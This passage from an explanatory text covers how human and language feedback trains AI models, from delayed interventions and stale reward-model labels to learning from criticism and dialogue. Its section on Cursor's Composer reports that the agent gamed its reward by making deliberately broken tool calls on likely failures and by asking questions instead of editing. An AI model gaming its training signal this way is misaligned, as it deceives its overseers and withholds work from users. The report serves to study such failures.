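A trainer can also take the controls when an agent gets into trouble, and the agent learns by imitating them. Lateness causes a different problem here. If someone grabs the coffee robot's arm only when the cup is about to tip, the robot learns how to rescue a tilting cup but not how to keep it level. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) point out in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that people may become slower to step in as the agent improves, because they trust it to recover from small mistakes.

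One experiment measured the harm from late takeovers by training a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of takeovers by a software expert. The agent's reward was 4,165 when the expert stepped in early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long delays, about 20% lower than with early takeovers. Spreading credit over the previous second, as TAMER does, wouldn't fix this, because the original mistake may have happened much earlier and the delay varies.

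In one method for training a driving agent, the person supervising it rates afterwards how late each takeover was, from 1 (after a minor mistake) to 4 (too late to prevent a crash). The software uses these ratings to compare stretches of driving. If a person stepped in despite tolerating large errors, that stretch was probably worse than one in which an equally or less tolerant person did not step in. The software learns a cost for each action from these comparisons, and trains the agent to avoid high-cost actions as well as to imitate the person.

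When human experts supervised a simulated car on a busy motorway, 34% of drives with the new method ended in a crash or off the road, compared with 85% for plain imitation of the takeovers. The figure rose to 50% without the extra unsupervised drives, and to 58% when the researchers replaced the ratings of lateness with rough guesses. At a roundabout, the method raised the completion rate from 61% to 72%. At a crossroads, it made no real difference to completion, but fewer drives ended in a crash or off the road.

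### When the trainer stops pressing

Trainers usually give less feedback over time. In Knox and Stone's Tetris experiment, most had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. Under the advantage reading, feedback should fade once the agent is well trained, but the software can't distinguish this from a trainer getting tired or bored. Neither COACH nor TAMER updates the agent when the trainer gives no feedback.

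Designers can try to keep trainers involved, but more feedback doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues analysed 51 people who trained Tetris agents over periods of up to a week. Some used the ordinary screen, some also saw a chart of the lines cleared in each game, and some saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

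| Screen | Feedback compared with ordinary screen | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 927 |
| With performance chart | +165% | 1,242 |
| With uncertainty chart | +390% | 645 |

The people who saw the uncertainty chart gave by far the most feedback, but their agents performed worst on average. Neither chart had a statistically significant effect on the final score, so the experiment is clear evidence that charts increase feedback but only weak evidence of how they affect the agent.

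Li and colleagues think people worked to improve whatever the chart displayed. The software calculated uncertainty from the distance between the current position and the nearest ones that already had feedback. A trainer could therefore lower the bars by pressing a key in unfamiliar positions, whether or not the judgement taught the agent anything useful about Tetris. Trainers with the uncertainty chart spread their feedback over a much wider range of positions, including many with a tall stack in the middle of the board, which the researchers thought unlikely to help. The few who concentrated their feedback trained better agents.

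Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used a cruder incentive. Whenever the trainer stopped giving feedback, the software made the agent play moves that it rated as worse. Trainers gave feedback more often as a result, but their agents performed worse than agents that always played their best move.

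## Collecting feedback in rounds during training

A trainer who watches an agent live always judges its current behaviour. Stored judgements apply to earlier behaviour, because training changes the policy after people have judged its outputs. A team can collect all its labels before training starts (*offline* training), collect them in rounds with training in between, or keep collecting them while the policy learns. For language models, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes collecting labels in rounds. Updating a large model is expensive, so the team gathers a large batch of comparisons between updates.

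Labels are *on-policy* if they are for outputs of the model currently in training. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who work with preference data use the term loosely, to include outputs from any closely related version of the model.

### Right about old outputs, wrong about new ones

Suppose a policy writes condolence letters of 50 or 100 words. People find the 50-word letters curt and usually choose the longer ones. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each word. It learns to add 0.06 points per word, which fits people's choices well.

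Training then makes the letters longer, until the policy writes letters of 200 or 250 words. People like 200-word letters as much as 100-word ones, but find 250-word letters rambling.

| Length of letter | Value to people | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 0 | 0 |
| 100 words | 3 | 3 |
| 200 words | 3 | 9 |
| 250 words | 0 | 12 |

For the old letters, the reward model correctly predicts that people choose the longer of two letters 95% of the time. It makes the same prediction for the new letters, but people choose the shorter one 95% of the time. If training continues, the scores will keep rising while the letters get worse.

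A million more comparisons of 50-word and 100-word letters wouldn't help, because they contain no information about rambling. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this problem is general. If a reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, the version that best fits the old outputs usually isn't the best fit for the new ones. Standard RLHF can then miss the best policy even with unlimited labels, and the KL penalty only reduces this problem.

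New comparisons of 200-word and 250-word letters would correct the error, but a reward model trained only on these would subtract points for every word and push the policy back towards curt letters. The team needs to keep both sets of comparisons and use a reward model flexible enough to fit both.

Ackermann and colleagues also found a way to get more out of old labels. They weight each comparison of outputs A and B by

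π_new(A) · π_new(B) / (π_old(A) · π_old(B))

Suppose one letter in ten was long when people made the original comparisons, and nine in ten are long now. If nothing else has changed, a pair of long letters gets a weight of (0.9 / 0.1)² = 81, a pair of short letters gets 1/81, and a mixed pair gets 1. Retraining with these weights fits the reward model to the letters the policy writes now. On summarisation and chatbot tasks, this method beat ordinary PPO and DPO without any new labels. But it can make training depend on very few judgements. Of 1,000 comparisons in the example, about ten would pair two long letters, and those ten would carry 81% of the total weight.

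### The early evidence for fresh labels

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tested the timing of labels by training some agents with comparisons gathered only at the start of training. These agents performed poorly, even though a script labeled the comparisons from the true score and so made no human errors. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

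They normally collected labels throughout training, at a decreasing rate. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons came from an untrained policy. The labelling rate then fell to half its initial level after two million time steps and to a third after four million. For Atari games, the reward model learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels didn't outweigh new ones as they accumulated.

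*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected feedback in rounds on a 52-billion-parameter language model. Crowdworkers chatted with the model and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For about five weeks, the researchers trained new reward models and policies roughly once a week, then had crowdworkers judge the new policies' replies. This added 22,000 comparisons to the existing data. RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so the researchers used several versions of the model at once to keep the data diverse.

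Bai and colleagues also ran a controlled test with two policies. One learned from 44,000 comparisons of the original model's replies, and the other from 44,000 comparisons split evenly among the original model, a system that usually picked the best of 16 replies, and the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports collecting labels on better outputs, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates, since only a third of the mixture came from them. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project.

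Meta used weekly rounds on a much larger scale for its chat model *Llama 2* (2023). Its 14 batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totalled more than 1.4 million. Meta trained five successive versions of the model with RLHF. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of the latest version's answers, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar outputs. In a discussion on Hugging Face, one of the paper's authors said that most of the gains came from Meta's own data rather than public datasets, probably because Meta's data matched the model's outputs. This is weak evidence that fresh comparisons help, since the later batches were also larger and came from more practised annotators.

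Working in rounds can also undo earlier progress. The third version of Llama 2's chat model learned only from the second version's answers, and it became worse at composing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all the earlier versions to the training data.

### Fresh outputs with a fixed judge

More recent experiments control the timing better, but they often refresh only the policy's outputs and keep the same automatic judge throughout. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and varied how often it generated new training answers. They used an answer checker to evaluate the maths and a fixed reward model to evaluate responses to open-ended requests.

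| New answers for training | Accuracy on maths problems | Win rate on open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Only before training (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every update (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Generating new answers during training helped in both kinds of task, and doing so every ten updates worked about as well as doing so after every update. On open-ended requests, generating them only every 100 updates made training too unstable.

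Unlike an answer checker, a reward model can become outdated as the policy changes. The reward model in this experiment favoured long answers, and the policy's answers grew longer during online training. New outputs reveal the policy's current mistakes, but an outdated reward model may score them wrongly. The experiment therefore supports generating new outputs during training, but it doesn't show how often people need to provide new labels.

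Fresh outputs aren't always better, either. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training on a model's own answers with training on answers from a public dataset, using the same automatic judge to label both. One round of training raised Llama 3's win rate by 9.5 points with its own answers and 3.1 points with the dataset. Zephyr, which started with a much lower win rate, gained 5.6 points from its own answers and 12.7 from the dataset. After a first round on the dataset, however, it gained 12.5 points from its own answers and only 3.0 from more of the dataset. Phi-2, the smallest of the three models, got slightly worse when it started with its own answers.

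Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied examples first and high-quality ones later. A weak model may write two bad answers, and choosing between them reveals little about what a good answer looks like. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a related limit: online training can do little to reinforce behaviour that the policy rarely produces. For example, if a chatbot never asks how well the user knew the person who died, no rater can prefer that question.

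### Products that learn from their users within hours

Some commercial products have far shorter rounds, because their users supply the signal as they work. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has published accounts of two such systems. The first is Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example: 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

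0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of +0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so Tab learns to show nothing when the chance is below 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method for Cursor's Tab estimates how to improve a policy from that policy's own actions. After each update, the old data comes from the previous policy, so Cursor sends the new version to users and collects fresh data. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The version released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If usage stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) but saw fewer unwanted ones.

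Acceptance rate can be a misleading target by itself. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on it could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The company also began to optimise for how much of the suggested code users keep.

Cursor's second system, Composer, is an agent that edits code and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, and tests the new version for regressions before releasing it. In live tests, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor gives no margins of error and no comparison with a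 slower cycle, so these figures don't show how much the speed of the updates contributed.

Composer also learned ways to game its reward. At first, the training software discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. If success earns 1 point, failure loses 1 point, and the agent has a 20% chance of success, an attempt with valid calls averages −0.6 points, while a discarded example counts as 0. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

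Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The engineers saw through monitoring that it was editing less, and they changed the reward. Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, but suggesting nothing is often the right choice for an autocomplete system, whereas a user who asks an agent for an edit usually wants one.

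Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is easier to catch with real users than in a simulated test, since users complain when the product stops helping them. But complaints only help with faults that users notice quickly. Composer currently receives feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a hidden bug may surface weeks later. Cursor expects feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, but more informative because users will judge complete results.

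### Recognising stale labels

The most direct test is to collect a small batch of comparisons on the current policy's outputs and see how often the reward model predicts them correctly. A fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the old labels are stale, because accuracy can also fall when the policy's answers improve and become harder to tell apart. Bai and colleagues' final reward model, which was trained on all their data, including the newest, predicted only 67% of choices between the weekly models' replies, compared with 74% of choices between the original model's replies.

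Near-ties also became much more common over *Llama 2*'s batches. Its reward model for helpfulness predicted 80.7% of the strongest preferences correctly but only 54.7% of the near-ties. If a test set contained only these two kinds of pair, and the share of near-ties rose from 50% to 80%, accuracy would fall from 68% to 60% without the reward model getting any worse. A fairer check uses only pairs with a strong preference. If accuracy falls on those too, and retraining on some of the new labels restores it on the remaining new ones, the old labels were probably stale.

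Ackermann and colleagues' weights can serve as a warning before anyone collects new labels. A standard statistic, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, estimates how many equally weighted comparisons the data is worth. For the 1,000 comparisons of condolence letters, the estimate is about 15.

### When a fixed dataset is good enough

A fixed set of comparisons is often enough for a short training run that keeps the policy close to the outputs people judged. It can also be the better starting point for a weak model, as it was for Zephyr. The timing of demonstrations matters less. Lambert explains that developers train a base model on them directly, which doesn't require contrasting answers from the current policy. For tasks with checkable answers, developers can use a fixed answer key to grade any number of new attempts.

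Teams that can't collect more labels can compromise by using a method like the one in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons and uses unlabelled outputs from the current model to set the size of each update. This can make the updates more cautious, but it doesn't measure whether people like the new outputs. For a long run on open-ended tasks, a team with a limited labelling budget should therefore save some of it until the policy has changed.

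## Training on written criticism

Suppose a model begins a condolence letter with "At least she lived a long life", and a reader comments that "at least" makes light of the death. Software has to convert this comment into a form that can change the model's weights. A judge could turn it into a score, such as three out of ten, but the score would record only how bad the letter was. Researchers have three main ways to keep more of the comment. The model can revise its answer and learn to imitate the revision, learn from a copy of itself that has read the comment, or learn to predict the comment.

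### Imitating a revised answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, call the first approach imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). They used it to train a model to summarise Reddit posts:

1. A model writes a summary of a post.
2. A person describes the summary's most important shortcoming.
3. The model writes five revisions, using the post, the summary and the comment.
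4. A language model picks the revision that seems to follow the comment best.
5. Engineers fine-tune a model to produce that revision from the post alone.

The last step leaves out the comment and the first summary, so the trained model should write the better version straight away.

After training on 5,000 revisions, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. For a model trained on 5,000 human-written summaries, the rate was 28.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then trained a reward model on comparisons and used it to choose the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model. The chosen summaries did as well as human ones, winning 50.8% of the time.

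The comments explain only part of the improvement. People preferred revisions to the original summaries 59.4% of the time when the model revised without a comment. That rose to 63.9% with a comment, and to 69.1% when a model also picked the best of the five revisions. The selected revisions addressed the main criticism only 57.4% of the time, so many training examples probably kept the fault. Smaller models could hardly use comments. When asked to remove particular offensive words from a sentence, a model with 175 billion parameters removed exactly those words 38.5% of the time, and one with 6.7 billion did so 8.2% of the time.

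### Learning from a better-informed copy

In *self-distillation*, a model learns from a copy of itself that has extra information. The copy with the information is the *teacher*, and the model without it is the *student*. The teacher doesn't have to write anything. The student writes a letter, and the teacher reads it with the comment in its prompt, predicting each next token as it goes. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, set out how these predictions become a weight update. At each position, the network gives every possible token v a raw score, which determines its probability. Training changes the student's score for v in proportion to

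p_teacher(v) − p_student(v)

Suppose the student gives "At" a 30% chance of opening the letter, while the teacher, with the comment in its input, gives it 5%. Training lowers the score for "At" in proportion to the difference, 0.25. If the student gives "I" a 20% chance and the teacher gives it 40%, training raises the score for "I" in proportion to 0.20. The optimiser works backwards through the network to find the weight changes that would produce these shifts. One comment can therefore provide a separate signal for every word in the letter.

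This works only if the comment changes the teacher's predictions. If the model doesn't understand the criticism, the teacher and student make the same predictions and the student doesn't change. Robert and Qader describe a method called SDPO that uses error messages from failed programs as the extra information.

The teacher can also write a new answer for the student to learn from, as in ILF, with a reward setting how strongly the student should copy it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) use this version in one of their two methods in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, and call the general approach reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF).

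### Why practice at revising barely helps the first attempt

A straightforward way to use criticism in reinforcement learning is to have the model answer, receive a criticism and answer again, and to train it to increase the total reward for both attempts. Song and colleagues found that this mostly teaches the model to revise. Rewarding the second attempt makes a good answer more likely when the prompt contains the problem, a failed attempt and a criticism, but a user's first message contains only the problem. For first attempts, the model still learns mainly from whether its answers were right or wrong, much as it would without criticism.

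On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, a model given two-attempt training solved 35.2% of puzzles on the first attempt and 63.6% on the second. Ordinary single-attempt training reached 37.3% on the first attempt. Two-attempt training suits a model that will be taught during a conversation, but most users want a good answer the first time.

*RLTF-SD*, the self-distillation method, trains the first attempt directly:

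1. The model makes eight attempts at a problem.
2. A critic comments on each attempt.
3. The model revises each attempt using the comment, with instructions to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the criticism.
4. A checker or judge scores all the attempts and revisions.
5. Training adjusts the probability of each revision *given only the original problem*, according to its advantage.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts continues alongside this.

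In theory, step 5 should also correct for the model having seen the criticism when it wrote the revision. The usual correction multiplies each update by the revision's probability without the criticism, divided by its probability with it. Small differences at each token multiply over a long answer. On competition maths problems, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of more than 10⁶¹, which would make training very unstable. Song and colleagues dropped the correction, accepting some bias, and got better results than with versions that limited the correction's size.

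### When good revisions teach nothing

Step 5 needs a baseline to turn rewards into advantages. The standard choice is GRPO's group average, here over the eight revisions, which leaves nothing to learn if all of them are right or all are wrong. With a success probability p and a group of N revisions, the chance of no update is

p^N + (1 − p)^N

For p = 0.95 and N = 8, this is 0.663 + 0.00000000004, or about 66%. About two thirds of the groups therefore provide no training signal for the first attempt, even though the revisions are nearly always right. At p = 0.99 the figure rises to 92%, so fewer groups provide a signal as the criticism improves.

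RLTF-SD uses the average reward of the *first attempts* as the baseline. Suppose two of eight first attempts and all eight revisions are correct. The baseline is 2/8 = 0.25, so each revision has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and training makes all of them more likely as first answers. A wrong revision would get −0.25. Once the model solves the problem every time without help, the baseline reaches 1 and the advantage of a correct revision falls to zero. In tests on the logic puzzles and maths, this baseline beat the standard one. Imitating only the correct revisions, which is close to ILF, did worse than using either baseline.

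### Predicting the criticism

The other RLTF method, *RLTF-FM*, shows the model a problem and its own attempt, and trains it to predict what the critic wrote. The loss is

−ln π(criticism | problem, attempt)

This method adds ordinary next-token training on the critic's words to two-attempt reinforcement learning. The added training does not directly reward correct solutions, but the network must detect unproved assumptions to predict that a critic will object to one in step two. Because the same weights produce the model's answers, this may improve them too.

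Training a model to predict criticism is most useful when the model almost always fails. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, training on rewards alone needs roughly 1,000 attempts to estimate reliably how the weights should change, whereas a model that predicts criticism can learn from every failed attempt. Song and colleagues support this with a mathematical analysis, but only for a simplified model early in training. A model trained this way can also criticise and revise its own answers without outside help, though in their tests the benefit levelled off after a few rounds.

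### Results by task

The learner was an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. These are its scores on the first attempt, with no criticism available:

| Task | Untrained | Single-attempt training | Two-attempt training | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tellers and liars | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Distances in a grid of 0s and 1s | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
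| Shortest path through a maze | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500, smaller training set | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500, larger training set | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024, smaller training set | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, larger training set | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Story writing (1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
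| General writing (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are largest on two of the puzzles, where ordinary training got stuck. In the maze task, ordinary training produced a model that answered "infeasible" for every maze, and criticism corrected this. Two-attempt training barely improves the first attempt, except on the grid puzzle. The AIME results are weak evidence because the exam has only 30 problems, so a gain of three percentage points is about one problem. Language models scored the writing, so the scores don't show that people would prefer it.

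RLTF-SD did worse on both the logic puzzles and maths when the researchers replaced each comment with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct. But the critic was a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, and its comments sometimes revealed nearly the whole solution. In one maze, its comment listed every square on the route to the destination. The experiment didn't include a model trained directly on the critic's own solutions, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from criticism and how much from access to a stronger model.

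A similar method works on tasks without a right answer. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, trained a model called DITTO to imitate people, for example by playing a character or making a student's typical mistakes. They put first attempts and revisions in one group and compared each one's score with the group's average. If every first attempt scores 0.4 and every revision 0.8, the average is 0.6, so training makes the revisions more likely and the first attempts less likely. DITTO averaged 0.726 across ten tasks, against 0.678 for GRPO without criticism and 0.533 before training. It beat GRPO on eight of the ten.

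### When a complete solution does harm

Giving the teacher more information can make the student worse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, trained agents to handle a shop's customer service and to buy products on a simulated website. These tasks take many turns, and at each one the agent chooses an action such as looking up an order. The researchers varied what the teacher saw when it rescored the agent's actions. The table gives success rates for a four-billion-parameter model:

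| Training method | Customer service | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| Teacher sees a complete successful attempt at every turn | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| Teacher sees the immediate response to each action | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| HINT: teacher also sees a short comment on the turn and the final outcome | 34.9% | 68.8% |
| GRPO, with eight attempts per task | 33.2% | 65.0% |

Training with a complete successful attempt also left a 30-billion-parameter model worse than before. Each result with this kind of teacher comes from a single run, but the harm appeared on every task and with both models.

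The likely cause is that the teacher rewards actions that match the demonstration even when they don't fit the student's situation. Suppose the demonstration is a successful attempt in which the agent found the order using the customer's email address. In the student's conversation, the customer gives a name and postcode instead. Searching by name is correct here, but a teacher with the demonstration in its prompt may still favour searching by email.

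HINT (Hindsight-INformed Turn-level self-distillation) avoids this by giving the teacher a comment on each turn. After the agent finishes, the same model reads the whole attempt and writes a short diagnosis of each turn, sometimes with a corrected action. The teacher sees the diagnosis for the turn it is scoring, but none of the later actions. In one case, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, then searched for that name and got the reply "user not found". The training signal from a teacher that saw only this reply was concentrated on the invented name, while the signal from HINT's teacher was concentrated on the decision to search. Across all turns where the agent chose the wrong tool, HINT raised the share of the training signal that fell on the tool's name from 2.2% to 37.6%.

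One of the researchers checked 75 comments and found that 17% were wrong and 15% were useless. Bad comments do limited harm in HINT because each one only influences the teacher's predictions for one turn. Imitating the corrected actions directly turns every bad correction into a training target, and this method scored only 29.1% on customer service. HINT's lead over GRPO on that task is small, but HINT used one attempt per task instead of eight and about half the computing time.

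### How much a critic should reveal

Complete solutions aren't always harmful. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, trained three models on maths problems, giving the teacher either a full solution or a short hint, such as the method's name or the problem type. Full solutions averaged 657 tokens and the hints 18 to 39. Both full solutions and hints improved all three models. In the main runs, the best hints beat full solutions by 1.4 percentage points with the four-billion-parameter model and 1.6 points with the eight-billion one. Full solutions did slightly better with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, perhaps because a weak model can't work out the missing steps. In repeated runs the differences were smaller, and the two methods tied for the smallest model. *PreSO* (2026) reports a larger contrast over time, with accuracy holding up when the teacher saw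 hints but falling steadily when it saw full solutions.

Robert and Qader suggest that this happens because a teacher given the answer does not need to express doubt, so it gives low probability to words like "wait" and "maybe". The student learns to drop these words and also stops checking its work and trying alternatives. Giving the teacher a full solution also changes its predictions at tokens that were already right. In one experiment they review, a critic model copied the correct steps of each attempt and rewrote only the wrong ones. Training with these corrections beat training with full solutions by 5.27 points.

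They also take a useful test from robotics, under which extra information is safe if the student could work it out from what it will see in use. This would explain why a critic could safely reveal the route through a maze, since the student can see the whole maze. The student in the customer service task, however, cannot know what happened in another conversation. A critic should therefore identify the fault and give enough help to fix that step, with more detail for weaker students, but avoid solutions that depend on facts the student won't have.

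### Who wrote the criticism

Most of this evidence comes from software criticising software:

| Experiment | Critic |
|---|---|
| First version of ILF (2022) | The researchers |
| ILF at scale (2023) | Hired annotators |
| RLTF | A larger language model |
| DITTO | A language model acting as judge |
| HINT | The agent's own model |

The hints in Tian and colleagues' experiment also came from a model, which wrote them from the reference solutions without seeing the student's attempts.

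The two ILF experiments suggest that results depend on who writes the criticism. In the first, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), the researchers commented on 100 summaries themselves, and a model trained on the revisions did better than an existing instruction-following model. When Scheurer and colleagues repeated this with 100 comments from hired annotators, the trained model did worse than the existing one. They think the researchers' comments more often spelled out what a good summary should include, while the annotators' were more varied. The critic in RLTF had instructions to give "concrete, actionable hints", so the RLTF results may not carry over to people who comment in their own way, let alone to ordinary users' replies, which developers can also use for self-distillation.

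## Teaching a model through dialogue

Written criticism usually addresses a single attempt, and training then builds the correction into the model's weights. In *dialogue-level teaching*, the teacher also responds to what the model does next. The model can improve during the conversation through *in-context learning*, in which the text in its input changes its behaviour but not its weights.

### One algebra mistake, five kinds of supervision

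Suppose a model has to solve 3(x − 2) = 12. It multiplies only the x by 3, writes 3x − 2 = 12 and gets x = 14/3 instead of the correct answer, 6.

| Supervision | What the teacher must supply | What the learner gets |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 out of 1 | The news that the solution failed |
| Comparison | A choice between this solution and another attempt | The news that the other attempt is better, though it may also be wrong |
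| Step label | "Wrong" beside 3x − 2 = 12 | The place of the mistake, but no remedy |
| Demonstration | A full solution: 3x − 6 = 12, 3x = 18, x = 6 | The right steps, with nothing about its own mistake |
| Dialogue | A reply to each attempt, such as "What else does the 3 multiply?" | A hint about its own mistake, another try, and help with whatever goes wrong next |

Unlike a demonstration, a reply in a dialogue addresses the particular mistake the learner made. Later help can also depend on how the learner responded to earlier help. Suppose the learner now correctly writes 3x − 6 = 12, but then subtracts 6 from the right-hand side instead of adding it, and gets 3x = 6. The teacher can stop explaining brackets and address the new mistake. If the learner had repeated the mistake with brackets, the teacher could have tried a simpler example, pointing out that 3(5 − 2) is 9 while 3 × 5 − 2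 is 13.

The learner can also ask a question, such as whether the 3 applies to the 2. The question shows the teacher what the learner hasn't understood, which a wrong answer may not reveal. The learner can't ask questions when the feedback consists of scores, comparisons, step labels or demonstrations. It also can't ask the judge anything when the feedback is a preference between whole conversations, because the judge only sees the conversations once they are over.

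Dialogue demands more of the teacher, who has to read each attempt, find the fault and stay until the conversation ends. The model may also repeat the mistake in its next conversation unless it is later trained on the transcript. Some researchers therefore use conversations to train lessons into a model's weights, while others train models to make better use of teaching in general.

### Learning from a teacher's replies

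In *Dialog-based Language Learning*, Weston (2016) tried to train a teacher's lessons into a model's weights, using ten kinds of supervision. The teachers were scripts with a few stock phrases. The learner was a small neural network that answered questions about short stories and films by choosing from a list. Some teachers only told the learner whether it was right. Others supplied the answer, gave a hint or waited for the learner to ask for help.

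In one training method, the network imitated only answers that had earned a reward. In another, *forward prediction*, it learned to predict the teacher's next reply. As with RLTF's method of predicting criticism, the network can do this well only if it works out the right answer. After training, the network answers questions without the part that predicts replies.

Forward prediction helped most when the answers in the training conversations were nearly always wrong. When only 1% were right and the teacher supplied corrections, it reached 58% accuracy on film questions, against 27% for imitation. It also reached 58% when the teacher gave no rewards. But when the teacher said only "right" or "wrong", it did no better than imitation, so the useful information was in the corrections.

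Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, replaced the scripts with crowdworkers. They first trained a network on 1,000 film questions with known answers. The network then answered 10,000 more, and workers wrote a reply to each answer. The table shows accuracy on new questions:

| Further training | No rewards | Every right answer rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating rewarded answers | 33.3% | 37.5% |
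| Predicting the workers' replies | 35.8% | 35.8% |
| Both | 43.1% | 44.1% |

When the network also learned from the replies, rewards added only one percentage point. However, the workers could see the correct answers and wrote just one reply to each attempt, so the task was more like grading than conversation.

Forward prediction can also fail as the learner improves. In a simulated test with several rounds of training, accuracy swung between 100% and about 30%. Once the network got nearly everything right, almost every reply was praise, so it could predict the replies without using the question. Training on equal amounts of praise and corrections fixed this.

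### Letting the learner ask

The same group then gave the network a way to ask for help. *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) describes a task in which a person asked the network about a film, but the relevant fact was missing from its memory. The network said it didn't know and asked for the answer, and the person replied in their own words. After several unrelated questions, the person asked the original one again.

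A network that could ask during both training and testing got 79.7% of these questions right, while one that never asked got 30.8%. A large gain was to be expected, since the person had supplied the answer. A network that could ask during training but not testing got only 13.7% right, worse than the one that never asked, because it had come to depend on help. When a network could only ask whether a particular fact was relevant, the scores followed the same order but were closer together, at 77.4% for asking in both phases, 71.2% for never asking and 67.9% for asking only in training.

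Asking also takes up the teacher's time. In a simulated version, the researchers gave 1 point for a right final answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one, and charged a cost c for asking. If p is the chance of a right answer without asking and q the chance after asking, the average rewards are 2p − 1 and 2q − 1 − c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

2(q − p) > c

A question that would raise the chance of success from 30% to 80% is worth asking if the penalty for asking is below 1 point. The networks learned to behave roughly this way. As the penalty rose, networks that lacked information they needed kept asking at higher penalties than those that already had enough.

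### Training a model to be taught

Language models can use some corrections within a conversation without any special training. In February 2026, two overlapping teams at Google DeepMind published closely related methods for strengthening this ability. Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, call theirs *reinforcement learning with language feedback* (RL2F). Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, took their name from research on how children learn to learn from other people. Both methods turn ordinary problems with checkable answers into lessons:

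1. The student, which is the model in training, attempts a problem.
2. Software checks the answer. If it is right, the conversation ends with a reward of 1.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher reads the attempt and writes a hint. The teacher can see the correct solution, or the results of tests on the student's program, but has instructions not to reveal the answer.
4. The student tries again with the whole conversation in view.
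5. If the student is still wrong after the last permitted attempt, the reward is 0.
6. Training makes the student's messages in successful conversations more likely.

The teacher can be a copy of the student. It doesn't need to be better at math than the student, because it has the solution and can use it to give useful hints.

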